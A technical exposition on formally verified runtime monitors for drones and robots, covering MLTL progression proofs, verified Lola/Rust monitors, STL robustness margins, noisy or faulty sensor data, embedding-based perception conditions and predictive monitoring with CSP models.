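A verdict has this meaning only if the monitor computes it as defined. Bauer and colleagues proved on paper that their automaton computes the correct verdict for every LTL formula and every finite trace. Bauer and Falcone stated a similar result for progression in 2012 without a proof. Amjad and colleagues proved it and checked the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step down to the basic rules of logic. They proved that after a finite trace u, the rewritten formula is equivalent to "true" exactly when every continuation of u satisfies the original formula, and equivalent to "false" exactly when none does. The theorem concerns the formula's meaning, so a monitor that doesn't fully simplify the formula can still deliver some verdicts late.

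Kosaian and colleagues' work on MLTL shows why such checking is worth the effort. A 2018 paper by Li and Rozier presented progression for MLTL with three theorems and a corollary, and proved them in 20 lines in total. When Kosaian and colleagues formalized these results in Isabelle/HOL, they needed about 1,900 lines and found that three of the four statements were wrong as written.

| Result | Statement | Correction | Lines on paper | Lines in Isabelle/HOL |
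|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Progressing φ through a whole trace gives the same formula as progressing it through the first k states and then through the rest | None to the statement, but one step needed a proof of its own | 6 | about 135 |
| Preservation | A trace satisfies φ exactly when the states after the first k satisfy the formula left after those k states | At least one state must remain | 5 | about 750 |
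| Correctness | A trace satisfies φ exactly when the formula left at the end is equivalent to "true" | The trace must be long enough | 6 | about 1,000 |
| Extension | If a trace satisfies φ, so does every longer trace that begins with it | The trace must be long enough | 3 | about 15 |

The error in the preservation theorem concerns empty traces. Take □[0,2] (speed < 50) and a trace with a single reading of 42. In MLTL this trace violates the formula, because the readings for steps 1 and 2 are missing and a missing reading cannot satisfy speed < 50. Progression through the one reading leaves the formula □[0,1] (speed < 50) and an empty trace. In MLTL, an "always" formula is satisfied if the trace ends before the formula's interval begins, so the empty trace satisfies the remaining formula. This contradicts the theorem's "exactly when", since the original trace violates the original formula.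 Requiring at least one state to remain after progression removes the problem.

The same convention makes the extension result false. A trace with a single reading of 42 satisfies □[1,3] (speed < 50) because it ends before step 1. If the next reading is 60, the longer trace violates the formula.

The gap in the correctness theorem was in the case for "or". The original argument relied on the false claim that α ∨ β is equivalent to "true" only if α or β is. For example, p ∨ ¬p is always true, although neither p nor ¬p is. The argument works once α and β have each become equivalent to "true" or "false", so Kosaian and colleagues require the trace to have at least as many states as the formula's computation length. This length is the formula's longest delay, calculated as for R2U2's queues, plus one for the current state, though it can be slightly shorter for formulas with "until".

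For ◇[0,5] p, this gives 5 + 1 = 6 states, or minutes 0 to 5 with one reading per minute. For the takeoff rule with an outer □[0,120], it gives 120 + 6 = 126 states. Kosaian and colleagues proved that after this many states, the remaining formula is always equivalent to "true" or "false" and no further state can change the answer. Every MLTL formula is therefore strongly monitorable.

These corrections didn't change the rewriting rules. The length requirement is usually easy to meet because flight traces are long, but it matters at the end of a log. If the recording stops at minute 3 and p has not yet held, MLTL's definition makes ◇[0,5] p false, even though the drone still had two minutes left. A program that applied the definition directly would report a missed deadline before the deadline had passed. R2U2 avoids this by giving a verdict only once no further state could change it.

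### From a proved algorithm to a running monitor

Isabelle/HOL can translate algorithms written in its own language into OCaml, Haskell, Scala or Standard ML. Kosaian and colleagues run their progression algorithm this way. Other groups have used the same translation to produce complete monitors, including VeriMon, whose logic can also express statements about all objects of some kind, and Vydra, which combines timed rules with regular expressions. Another monitor, for rules about the past, was produced using Coq, a different proof assistant.

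Exported code can also serve as a reference for testing faster, unverified programs. Wang, Kosaian and Rozier (2025), in *Formally Verifying a Transformation from MLTL Formulas to Regular Expressions*, did this for WEST, a tool that shows engineers which traces satisfy a formula. WEST describes the traces by patterns with one symbol per proposition and time step: 1 for true, 0 for false and S for either. For ◇[0,2] p, the patterns amount to "1,S,S", "S,1,S" and "S,S,1". The proof took about 7,400 lines, and the exported program was nearly as fast as the optimised, unverified version of WEST.

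Another approach is to prove each generated monitor correct rather than the program that generates it. In *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications*, Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues (2020) present a compiler for Lola, the stream language from which RTLola developed. The compiler translates a specification into a Rust program and adds annotations that state what each part should compute. Viper, a set of verification tools, then tries to prove that the program matches the annotations, has no memory faults and always terminates. The proof holds for traces of any length.

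One mistake that such a proof excludes involves two streams. Stream b is its own previous value plus one, and stream a is the current value of b plus one, with 0 standing in for missing values:

```
output a: Int32 := b[ 0, 0] + 1
output b: Int32 := b[-1, 0] + 1
```

The correct values are 1, 2, 3 for b and 2, 3, 4 for a. A monitor that computed the streams in the order they appear would use the old value of b each time and get 1, 2, 3 for a. If a were part of a timeout, the alarm would come one step late. The compiler analyses the dependencies between streams and computes b first.

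For every specification they tried, Finkbeiner and colleagues either obtained a proof or found an error in the specification. But the proofs took a lot of computing time, and the amount varied greatly, even between runs on the same monitor. This matters more when an operator wants to change a rule during a mission than when the rules are fixed.

### What the proofs leave out

Only some tools have a formally proved translation from the specification to executable code, which is Schirmer's reason for describing generated monitors as correct by construction. The queue errors in version 3.0 of R2U2 occurred even though the monitor's algorithm had a proof on paper. Like Aurandt and her co-authors, Finkbeiner and colleagues consider it particularly hard to verify programs that interpret a specification as they run.

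Even a monitor with a machine-checked proof depends on several things that the proof does not cover:

- **The tools.** The proof in Isabelle/HOL is about the algorithm. The software that exports it as a program, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, and the processor could all introduce errors. The Rust monitors depend on their compiler as well, and on Viper and the solver behind it.
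- **The input.** In the proofs, the trace is simply given. If a sensor reports 610 ft when the drone is at 490 ft, a perfectly correct monitor accepts the takeoff.
- **The formula.** A proof relates the monitor to the formula, not to the rule that the engineer had in mind. A monitor for the emergency landing rule with the wrong distance would have passed every proof described so far.

Nobody can prove that a formula matches an intention, because the intention is not written in a formal language. But engineers can write down some consequences the specification should have and check whether it has them.

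### Checking the specification before deployment

*Monitoring with Verified Guarantees* (Dauer, Finkbeiner and Schirmer, 2021) addresses monitors that trigger emergency procedures, as a recent aviation standard proposes. An error in the specification of such a monitor could itself endanger the aircraft. The paper extends Lola with two keywords, "assume" and "assert". The engineer uses "assume" to state a condition on the monitor's inputs, and "assert" to state a condition that should always hold for its outputs if the assumption is met. Software checks the assertions before the monitor is deployed.

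Schirmer's thesis gives a simplified example with three recovery actions:

| Action | Condition that triggers it |
|---|---|
| Stop the takeoff | altitude < 1 m, speed < 10, and more than 20 from the end of the runway |
| Open the parachute | outside the permitted area, and altitude > 100 m |
| Climb for another landing attempt | landing, altitude ≥ 10 m, and either too fast or landing gear not ready |

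The first assertion is that the monitor never triggers two of these actions at once. For two of the three pairs, the altitudes are enough to prove it. An aircraft below 1 m cannot be above 100 m, and it cannot be at 10 m or higher. The parachute and the new landing attempt are different, because both conditions allow an altitude of, say, 150 m. The engineer therefore adds an assumption from the operating plan, that the aircraft never lands outside the permitted area:

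¬(landing ∧ outside permitted area)

The parachute can open only when the aircraft is outside the area, and the new attempt can start only when it is landing, so under this assumption the two cannot happen at the same time. A second assertion, that the parachute opens only above 100 m, needs no assumption.

The proof holds only if the assumption is true, and the software accepts the assumption without checking it. If wind carries the aircraft over the boundary during a landing approach, the monitor could trigger both actions. An assumption is a condition on the data, so a monitor can check it during the flight. Schirmer develops this as an extension.

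Assertions also cover only what someone thought to assert. Taken literally, the first condition in the table is true of an aircraft standing at the start of the runway, so the monitor would command it to abandon every takeoff before it began, and both assertions would still hold.

To check an assertion, a tool called SpecVerifier translates the specification into logical and arithmetic conditions for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying such conditions. The solver looks for a run in which the assumptions hold, the streams have the values the specification gives them, and the assertion fails. If no such run exists, the assertion is proved. If the solver finds one, the engineer can use it to locate the error.

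A flight has no fixed number of steps, so the tool uses induction. It checks three situations separately:

- **The beginning**, where references to earlier values find nothing and the monitor uses default values.
- **The middle**, where all the values exist. Here the tool may take for granted that the assertion held at the neighbouring steps.
- **The end**, where references to later values find nothing.

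If all three checks succeed, the assertion holds at every step of every run that meets the assumptions. The reverse is not true, because the tool also rejects some correct specifications. Schirmer gives this one, where the input a is at most 10:

```
output sum := if sum[-1, 0] ≤ 10 then 0 else sum[-1, 0] + a
assert <a1> sum ≤ 100
```

The sum starts at 0 and stays there, so the assertion always holds. But in the middle case, the solver assumes only that the previous sum was at most 100. It can set the previous sum to 95, add 10 and get 105, a violation that cannot occur in a real run. The engineer could assert sum = 0 instead. If the previous sum was 0, the next one is also 0, so the induction succeeds.

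Dauer and colleagues applied the method to specifications from aviation and found safety-critical errors. Some were wrong default values, and others were complex errors in the algorithms that led to unexpected patterns over time. Default values are easy to overlook. For example, a drone monitor from Finkbeiner and colleagues raises an alarm if the altitude is below 200 in the previous, current and next reading, and it uses 0 for any reading that doesn't exist. The first reading has no previous one, so the monitor counts the missing reading as low, and two real low readings are enough for an alarm. An assertion that every alarm follows three real readings below 200 would fail in the check of the beginning.

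According to Schirmer, the solver answered all the group's queries within seconds. Deciding what to assume and assert takes more effort and requires someone who knows both the aircraft and the specification.

### Leaving the system undisturbed

A correct monitor can still slow down or crash the system it watches. Engineers can partly rule this out by proof.

Memory is the easiest part to verify. The Rust monitors of Finkbeiner and colleagues reserve all their memory at the start, and the compiler calculates the amount from the specification. Because the monitor is also proved free of memory faults, it cannot gradually use up the computer's memory or overwrite the flight software's data, and on any platform with enough memory it will not crash.

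Timing is harder to guarantee, because the proof also shows that the monitor terminates, but not how soon. If the monitor shares a processor with a controller that runs 100 times per second, a monitor step that takes 50 milliseconds could make the controller miss several turns. Preventing this requires a separate bound on the longest step, such as those for R2U2, and a scheduler that enforces the monitor's share of the processor.

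Separate hardware that can only listen to the data bus, like R2U2's on the Swift, avoids the problem even if the monitor's program contains errors. But any code added to the flight software to publish more values takes up time and could contain faults, so engineers have to verify it along with the rest of that software. Schirmer therefore recommends extracting only the signals that the specification requires.

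Proofs that a monitor does not interfere with the system no longer apply once a verdict can open a parachute, because the monitor is then supposed to interfere. Engineers can still prove limits on the interference, such as that the parachute opens only above 100 m. That proof is about the altitude in the monitor's data, which may differ from the aircraft's actual altitude.

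## Safety margins and imperfect sensor data

A monitor checks measured values, which can differ from what the aircraft is really doing. Doherty and colleagues give the example of a speed limit, □(speed ≤ T). The monitor evaluates this formula on states estimated from sensor data, so it requires that the estimated speed, rather than the true speed, never exceed T. If the estimate is too high, the monitor can report a violation that never happened, and if it is too low, the monitor can miss a real one. Under a limit of 50, a reading of 90 is strong evidence of speeding, while a reading of 51 may be only noise, but the monitor returns "false" for both.

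### Robustness values

A robustness value is a number whose sign shows whether the trace satisfies the formula and whose size shows by what margin. A value of zero can occur in either case. A speed of exactly 50 violates "below 50" and an altitude of exactly 600 ft satisfies "at least 600 ft", but both have a margin of zero.

Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed such values for MTL. For STL, the value of a formula at time t follows from the values of its parts:

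| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| alt ≥ 600 | alt(t) − 600 |
| speed < 50 | 50 − speed(t) |
| ¬φ | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| □[a,b] φ | the smallest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
| ◇[a,b] φ | the largest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the largest value, over all times t′ between t + a and t + b, of min(ψ at t′, lowest φ from t until just before t′) |

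The value of an "always" formula is the smallest margin in its interval, and the value of an "eventually" formula is the largest. On the takeoff trace, the margins for alt ≥ 600 at minutes 0 to 5 are −600, −540, −450, −340, −220 and −110 ft. The largest is 490 − 600 = −110, so ◇[0,5] (alt ≥ 600) has the value −110 ft at minute 0, which means the drone missed its target by 110 ft.

The takeoff command has no margin, since it is either present or absent. An engineer can give it the value +∞ when it is present and −∞ when it is absent. At minute 0, the implication then has the larger of the values −∞ and −110, which is −110. At the other minutes there is no command, so the implication has the value +∞. The outer □ takes the smallest of these values, so the whole rule has the value −110 ft.

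A robustness value can be misleading when the condition of a rule is itself a measured quantity. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, discuss the rule that whenever a request signal is at least 3, a grant signal must reach 3 within five time units. In one example, the grant falls short by 2, but the robustness value is only −1, because lowering the request by 1 would have made the rule irrelevant. They therefore also support a version of STL that separates a system's inputs from its outputs. With the request fixed, the value is −2, which measures how far the grant fell short.

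Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, also define margins in time, which measure how far a trajectory is in time from satisfying or violating a property. A drone that reached 600 ft ten seconds before the five-minute deadline would have a small margin in time, even if it climbed to 900 ft in those ten seconds. That margin matters when the sensor's clock and the monitor's clock disagree.

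### What a margin guarantees

Suppose that every reading is within e of the true value. The margin of alt ≥ 600 is then also within e of its true value, because subtracting 600 doesn't change the error. Reversing the sign doesn't change its size either. If no number in a list is wrong by more than e, the smallest and the largest number in the list are also wrong by at most e. Every operator in the table uses only these steps, so the robustness value of the whole formula is within e of the value for the true signal. It follows that:

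- if the value is greater than e, the true signal satisfies the formula;
- if the value is less than −e, the true signal violates the formula;
- otherwise, the verdict on the true signal is open.

With an altimeter accurate to 20 ft, the true value for the takeoff rule lies between −130 and −90 ft. This whole range is negative, so the drone did miss the deadline.

Suppose a sensor accurate to within 2 gives readings of 44, 47, 49, 51 and 48 under the speed rule. The margins are 6, 3, 1, −1 and 2, so the smallest is −1, and a monitor that uses only the readings returns "false". But the true smallest margin could be anywhere from −3 to 1, so the drone may not have broken the rule. For example, if the fourth reading was 2 too high and the others were exact, the drone never went above 49.

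An engineer has to decide what the monitor should do in the open cases. If it reports a violation only when the value is below −e, it avoids false alarms, but the drone can travel at a true speed of almost 54 without an alarm when the sensor reads 2 too low. If it reports a violation whenever the value is e or less, it catches every real violation at the times of the readings, but the drone must keep its measured speed below 48 to avoid alarms.

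The error bound must apply to the quantity that the formula constrains. If a rule limits the difference between two altimeter readings, and each reading may be wrong by up to 20 ft, the difference may be wrong by up to 40 ft. A rule that combines altitude and speed mixes feet with units of speed, so a single e cannot apply to both. Dividing each margin by its own sensor's error bound solves this problem, because the verdict is then certain whenever the combined value is greater than 1 or less than −1.

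The calculation can also leave a verdict open unnecessarily. The value that Fainekos and Pappas's algorithm computes never exceeds the true distance to the nearest trace with the opposite verdict, but it may be smaller. The true distance is much harder to calculate. For example, the formula (alt ≥ 600) ∨ ¬(alt ≥ 600) is true at every altitude, yet its computed value at 610 ft is only 10. With an error of 20 ft, the margin test would leave the verdict open.

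The guarantee so far covers only the moments when the sensor took a reading. In principle, the drone could have risen above 600 ft between minutes 4 and 5 and come down again. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robust sampling for MITL specifications*, show that if a signal's changes meet certain conditions, a large enough margin on the samples also determines the verdict for the continuous signal. Suppose this drone can climb or descend by at most 180 ft per minute. Even if the altimeter read 20 ft too low both times, the drone went from 400 to 510 ft in the last minute and could have reached at most (400 + 510 + 180) / 2 = 545 ft on the way. The violation is therefore certain for the whole five minutes.

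A safety margin accounts for sensor error only if the assumed error bound is correct. The lidar on one of Amazon's MK30 drones indicated that the drone was on the ground when it was at 217 ft. An error bound is unlikely to allow for an altitude error that large, so a monitor using the lidar would have returned a wrong verdict with a margin well above the bound.

### Computing the value during a flight

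RTAMT (Real-Time Analog Monitoring Tool) is a Python library that generates monitors from STL formulas to compute robustness values. It works with the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of tools for robot software, and with MATLAB/Simulink, which engineers use to model control systems. Yamaguchi and colleagues demonstrate it on a controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. In one run, the output stays below the limit and the robustness value is +0.048, which is the smallest gap between the output and the limit. In another, the output overshoots and the value is −0.198, because it exceeds the limit by as much as 0.198.

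During a flight, the value of ◇[0,5] (alt ≥ 600) for minute 0 depends on readings that do not exist yet. RTAMT's solution is to wait. It first calculates how far into the future the formula can refer, using nearly the same arithmetic as R2U2 uses for its longest delays. The takeoff deadline reaches five minutes ahead. RTAMT then rewrites the formula so that it refers only to the past and evaluates the new version five minutes later. Yamaguchi and colleagues call this step pastification. Without its outer □, the takeoff rule becomes:

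"If the command was 'takeoff' exactly five minutes ago, then at some moment in the last five minutes the altitude was at least 600 ft."

At minute 5, the monitor takes the highest of the last six readings, subtracts 600 and gets −110. The outer □ has no time limit, so a monitor would wait forever for its value. An engineer can instead use "historically", the past-time version of "always", which gives the worst value so far.

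The robustness value takes longer to determine than a true-or-false verdict. If the drone reaches 610 ft at minute 3, it has met the deadline and R2U2 can immediately return "true". The robustness value is then at least 10 ft, but it may still increase until minute 5 if the drone keeps climbing. However, engineers can track the value over time, and a shrinking margin can serve as an early warning.

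RTAMT can treat time as discrete or dense. In discrete time, it evaluates the formula only at regularly spaced samples. In dense time, values can change at any moment, and the monitor assumes that each value stays constant until the next one arrives. For a quantity that changes continuously, such as altitude, this assumption introduces its own error.

### Rules that tolerate noise

The margin test requires a bound on the error of every reading. Doherty and colleagues had noisy sensors in which a single reading might be wrong for no lasting reason, and they dealt with this in the formulas themselves. Instead of requiring every speed reading to be at most T, they suggest:

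□ ◇[0,τ] (speed ≤ T)

At every moment, the measured speed must be within the speed limit at some point in the next τ units of time, so an isolated high reading no longer violates the rule. If τ is one second and the sensor takes a reading every 100 milliseconds, the monitor reports a violation only after eleven consecutive readings above the speed limit.

They consider false alarms a serious problem, sometimes worse than missing a failure that is not catastrophic. A missed failure may prevent the aircraft from achieving one of its goals, but a recurring false alarm could halt the whole mission because the system would keep trying to recover from a fault that doesn't exist.

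This also makes the monitor ignore real violations shorter than τ. Noise can hide longer violations too, because a single reading within the limit restarts the count. Suppose a drone flies at a constant 51 under a limit of 50, and each reading has an independent error spread evenly between −2 and 2. A quarter of the readings will then be below 50. It takes about 90 readings on average before eleven in a row exceed the limit, so the monitor needs about nine seconds to report a violation that it would have reported after one second with a perfect sensor.

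A stricter version is the nested formula from the group's timing tests, which requires an unbroken period within the limit soon after any reading above it:

□(speed > T → ◇[0,τ] □[0,τ′] (speed ≤ T))

A drone whose speed keeps crossing the limit can satisfy the first version forever, but it violates this one if it never stays within the limit for τ′. However, a drone that has returned to a safe speed also fails this version if sensor noise keeps pushing its measured speed above the limit before τ′ has passed.

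Neither formula makes the verdict certain. For the readings 44, 47, 49, 51 and 48, taken one second apart, the rule □ ◇[0,1] (speed < 50) has a smallest margin of 1 over the complete windows. With a sensor error of 2, the readings 49 and 51 could correspond to true speeds of 51 and 53, which would violate even the tolerant rule. An engineer with a reliable error bound e can combine the two methods by writing the tolerant rule and requiring a margin greater than e.

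### Late and missing readings

Sensor data can also arrive late or not at all. In the Linköping system, the DyKnow software waits for late readings before it builds a state, and this wait adds to any delay that the formula allows. If DyKnow waits half a second and the formula allows one second of speeding, the monitor reports the violation about a second and a half after the speeding begins. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers more than 22 metres in that time.

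Doherty and colleagues suggest extrapolating from earlier values to fill short gaps, and smoothing the readings or combining several sensors to reduce noise. They acknowledge that none of these measures can guarantee a correct state in a distributed system. Extrapolation works well for quantities that change slowly. If the reading for minute 5 of the takeoff trace were missing, the monitor could assume that the drone climbed another 120 ft, as it did in the minute before, and use 500 ft. The last known value is unreliable for a condition such as "the box is attached", because a box can fall off in an instant.

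Sometimes the monitor can reach a definite verdict without the missing reading. The altimeter read 380 ft at minute 4, so the drone was at 400 ft at most, allowing for the altimeter's error. If it can climb no more than 180 ft per minute, it was at 580 ft at most when the deadline passed, so the violation is certain.

### Lost, repeated, reordered and corrupted states

Messages from the Mars Science Laboratory, the Curiosity rover's mission, sometimes arrive out of order. On unmanned aircraft, lost telemetry has produced false readings that forced engineers to adjust their monitors by hand. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) cite both cases in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* and present a logic for working out what a monitor can still conclude from such data. The paper describes four faults that can occur between the sensor and the monitor: a state can be lost, repeated,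 swapped with a neighbouring state, or replaced by any other state.

They call a verdict trustworthy under a given fault if, whenever the monitor reaches it on the received trace, it is also correct for the trace the sensor sent. The table applies this definition to the speed rule and the takeoff deadline ◇[0,5] p, for a monitor that measures time by counting states.

| Single fault | Speed rule, "false" | Speed rule, "not yet known" | Deadline, "true" | Deadline, "false" |
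|---|---|---|---|---|
| State repeated | trustworthy | trustworthy | trustworthy | not trustworthy |
| Neighbouring states swapped | trustworthy | trustworthy | not trustworthy | not trustworthy |
| State lost | trustworthy | not trustworthy | not trustworthy | not trustworthy |
| State corrupted | not trustworthy | not trustworthy | not trustworthy | not trustworthy |

The speed rule doesn't depend on the order of the states, so repetitions and swaps don't affect the result. If a state is lost, a reported violation is still real, but a trace without violations proves little, because the lost reading might have been the one above the limit. The deadline is more fragile, because after a state is lost, the reading from minute 6 becomes the sixth to arrive and the monitor treats it as the reading from minute 5. A drone that reached 600 ft a minute late would then appear to be on time. Time stamps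 prevent this error, because the monitor can use them to restore the order and detect where a reading is missing.

Monitoring supports no conclusions without an assumed limit on the number of faults. Ferguson and colleagues prove that losses, repetitions and corruptions together can otherwise turn any nonempty trace into any other.

Their main example concerns corrupted states. Let B be a condition on a single state, such as "speed is at least 50", and suppose that at most l states have been corrupted. They prove that if the monitor receives B at least k + l times, then B actually held at least k times. With at most two corrupted states, three readings of 50 or more therefore prove that the drone broke the speed limit at least once. They also prove that any other LTL condition on the received data that establishes the same fact is at least as demanding, so no LTL test can be more sensitive.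 If the monitor receives B fewer than k times, this proves only that B held fewer than k + l times. Even if no reading reaches 50, the drone may therefore have broken the limit in two states.

This approach complements the margin test, which allows a small error in every reading. It allows a few readings to be wrong by any amount but requires the rest to be exact. The resulting condition, "B occurs at least k + l times", is an ordinary LTL formula, so existing monitors could check it.

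Two channels together can provide more information than either alone. Suppose one channel may have swapped two neighbouring states, while the other may have corrupted one state. Both report that the drone was first in a low altitude band, then in a middle band, then in a high one, and the bands don't overlap. From the first channel alone, the true order could be middle, low, high. From the second alone, any one of the three reports could be wrong. But if two of these states had been swapped, two of the second channel's reports would be wrong, and that channel can have only one error. Ferguson and colleagues prove that in this case every report except the last is correct. The last is uncertain because the first channel might have swapped it with the state that followed. These results are theoretical, and their usefulness in flight depends on whether engineers can justify a limit on the number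 of faults.

### Ambiguous observations

A sensor reading can arrive on time and uncorrupted but still not show which proposition is true. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) describes a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. The monitor sometimes cannot distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or gamma radiation from alpha and beta radiation.

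Standard monitors treat a proposition that is missing from a state as false, which can cause a false alarm. One rule in the simulation requires the rover not to abandon its mission and return to base unless it has detected gamma radiation:

□(¬gamma → ¬return)

In their example, the rover detects gamma radiation and returns, as it should. The monitor receives "return" but not "gamma", because it cannot distinguish between kinds of radiation. It therefore treats gamma radiation as absent and reports a violation.

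Ferrando and Malvone replace each proposition with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false". They group propositions that the monitor cannot distinguish. A group counts as true only if all its members are true, and as false only if all are false. Otherwise, the monitor has no information about it. When the rover returns, gamma radiation is present but the other kinds are not, so the group is neither true nor false and the monitor does not raise a false alarm.

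Their monitor has six verdicts instead of three. Besides "true", "false" and "not yet known", it has one for formulas that no future observation can settle, and two for formulas that can now be settled only as true or only as false. In the rover example, the verdict after the return is that the monitor can never establish that the rule holds but could still detect a violation. Ferrando and Malvone prove that a verdict of "true" or "false" from the ambiguous data would be the same with complete information. To guarantee this, the monitor leaves more cases undecided, though they suggest that it could leave fewer by actively seeking better information.

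### Propositions from a learned model

Sensors measure altitude and speed almost directly. For conditions such as "the gripper is holding the object" or "the lane ahead is closed", a system usually depends on camera images, which a learned model has to turn into propositions. Engineers usually train or adapt a detector for each condition, so a rule about something new may require another detector, with its own errors.

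*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoids separate detectors by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained neural network, the encoder, computes from an image. Images of similar scenes tend to have nearby embeddings. In embedding temporal logic (ETL), an engineer specifies a condition by supplying one or more reference images. The condition holds if the distance d from the current image's embedding to the nearest reference embedding is at most a threshold ε. The temporal operators work as in LTL.

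The difference ε − d serves as a robustness value. In one example, the reference images show an object that a robot has not grasped, the threshold ε is 0.409, and the rule is that the object must stay ungrasped. Over four frames, the distance d rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The robustness value is positive for the first three frames and about −0.02 for the fourth, in which the robot has grasped the object and violated the rule.

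Choosing the threshold is difficult because a distance of 0.409 has no physical meaning. One method picks the threshold with the highest F1 score on recordings where the true answer is known for every frame. The F1 score combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the monitor detects), and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

The other method, conformal calibration, limits the risk of missing real cases:

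1. Collect n recorded runs in which the condition holds at least once.
2. In each run, find the largest distance among the frames in which the condition really holds. A smaller threshold would miss at least one of these frames.
3. Sort the n distances and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and α is the accepted risk.

With 40 runs and a risk of 10%, k is 37. Kapoor and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the monitor will then detect the condition in every frame of a new run where it holds. The proof works for any encoder, but it requires the new run and the recorded ones to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same conditions, so their order carries no information.

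### How well the learned propositions worked

Kapoor and colleagues first tested ETL on 100 simulated runs of a car in a flat area with three marked zones. They compared its output with the car's exact position. For single conditions, F1 scores were between 0.80 and 0.85, and the monitor's output matched the exact answer in more than 96% of frames. For the rule "reach A, then B", the monitor was right in every run.

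The 98.6% agreement for reaching zone A overstates how well the monitor detected that condition. Precision was 0.87 and recall was 0.83, which together with the agreement imply that the car was in the zone in only about 5% of frames. A monitor that always reported "not there" would therefore have agreed about 95% of the time. Conformal calibration with a risk of 10% raised recall to 0.93 but lowered precision to 0.79. Calibration made almost no difference for the zone that the car had to avoid, where missed detections matter most. Recall for that zone went from 0.94 to 0.92, and about three in ten detections were false alarms with or without calibration.

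The next tests used simulated robot arms. Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL with two methods that also use embeddings but look for images unlike those in successful runs.

| Task | ETL | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
| Picking up and placing an object | 0.961 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Average F1 score | 0.817 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

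ETL had the best average, but its lead was small. With the conformal threshold, its average fell to 0.789, level with logpZO. All three methods did poorly at sorting.

In the last test, the monitor had to recognise the phases of a task, such as moving one object and then another, in five recordings of real robots from a public dataset. ETL's average F1 score was 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model asked about each phase. ETL identified the correct order of the phases in four recordings and failed in the fifth, where the phases looked too similar. Because the sample is very small and the comparison model is a small one from 2024, the test is weak evidence of how current vision-language models would perform.

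### Guarantees when the perception model errs

The margin test doesn't carry over to embeddings. An altimeter's manufacturer can state that its readings are within 20 ft of the true altitude. Nobody can give a similar bound for the distance between the embeddings of a camera image and a reference image, because a change of light may move the embedding further than a dropped box does. A large robustness value in ETL means that the image closely resembles a reference image, which is good evidence about the scene but not proof.

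The statistical guarantee of conformal calibration covers only missed detections of the calibrated condition, so the choice of condition matters. Suppose a drone must keep its box attached, and an engineer calibrates "the box is attached" so that the monitor almost never misses it. The threshold will be loose, and the monitor may also accept a picture of an empty hook as showing an attached box. It would then fail to report a lost box, the failure it is meant to detect. The engineer should instead calibrate "the box is missing", so that the guarantee covers the dangerous case and most errors are false alarms.

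The guarantee also applies to only one condition at a time. If a rule uses two conditions, each with a 10% risk of a missed detection somewhere in the run, the risk of missing at least one can be as high as 20%. The guarantee also no longer holds when the surroundings change. For example, if a drone's threshold was set using summer flights and the drone then encounters snow, the recorded runs don't represent the new conditions. The real risk could then be far above 10%. The calibration would not reveal this, but a comparison with an independent sensor might.

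## Predicting a violation before it happens

Because an ordinary monitor counts even continuations that no real drone could fly, it reports the violation on the takeoff trace only at minute 5. Suppose, however, that an engineer knows the drone can climb at most 150 ft per minute. The monitor can then add the largest possible gain to each reading:

| Minute | Altitude (ft) | Highest possible altitude at minute 5 (ft) | Verdict |
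|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 750 | not yet known |
| 1 | 60 | 660 | not yet known |
| 2 | 150 | 600 | not yet known |
| 3 | 260 | 560 | false |

At minute 2, the drone could still meet the deadline by climbing at its full rate for three minutes. At minute 3, it could reach only 560 ft at that rate, so the violation is certain two minutes before the deadline. With a looser climb limit of 180 ft per minute, the drone could still reach 620 ft from minute 3, and the monitor could not predict the violation until minute 4.

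### Verdicts that rely on a model

The climb limit is a simple example of a model, which describes all the runs that a system can produce. Predictive semantics keeps the three-valued definition of a verdict but considers only the continuations that the model allows. For a trace u and a model M, these are the continuations σ for which uσ is a run of M. The verdict on a formula φ is "true" if uσ ⊨ φ for all of them and "false" if uσ ⊨ φ for none.

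With fewer continuations to consider, a verdict can come earlier but never later. As long as the real system stays within the model, the real flight is one of these continuations, so a verdict of "true" or "false" is certain to be right. If the system leaves the model, the verdict can be wrong. For example, an updraft that lifted the drone 200 ft in each of the last two minutes would take it from 260 to 660 ft, and the "false" at minute 3 would have been wrong.

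An engineer who is unsure of the climb limit should therefore set it too high rather than too low. A model that overestimates the drone's abilities only delays verdicts, but one that omits something the drone can do may produce wrong verdicts.

### Checking the model during the run

If the model cannot produce the observed trace, it allows no continuations of that trace. It is then trivially true both that every continuation satisfies φ and that none does, so the definition no longer gives a single verdict. A predictive monitor therefore has to check the trace against the model as well as the formula.

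Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, describe a monitor that does both. Its model is written in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a notation that describes a system by the order in which events can occur. Engineers often have such a model already from the design stage. The monitor handles each new event in two steps:

1. A program called Varanus checks whether the CSP model allows the event at this point. If not, the verdict is "rejected" and prediction stops.
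2. Otherwise, the monitor computes the verdict from two automata, one for the formula and one for its negation, much as an ordinary three-valued monitor does. Each automaton is combined with the model, so that only runs of the model count.

"Rejected" means that the monitor no longer has a basis for predictions, not that the system has violated the formula. The check can't detect a departure in advance. In the updraft example, a monitor of this kind would return "false" at minute 3 and "rejected" at minute 4, when the drone had gained more than 150 ft in a minute. The operator would then know not to rely on the earlier verdict.

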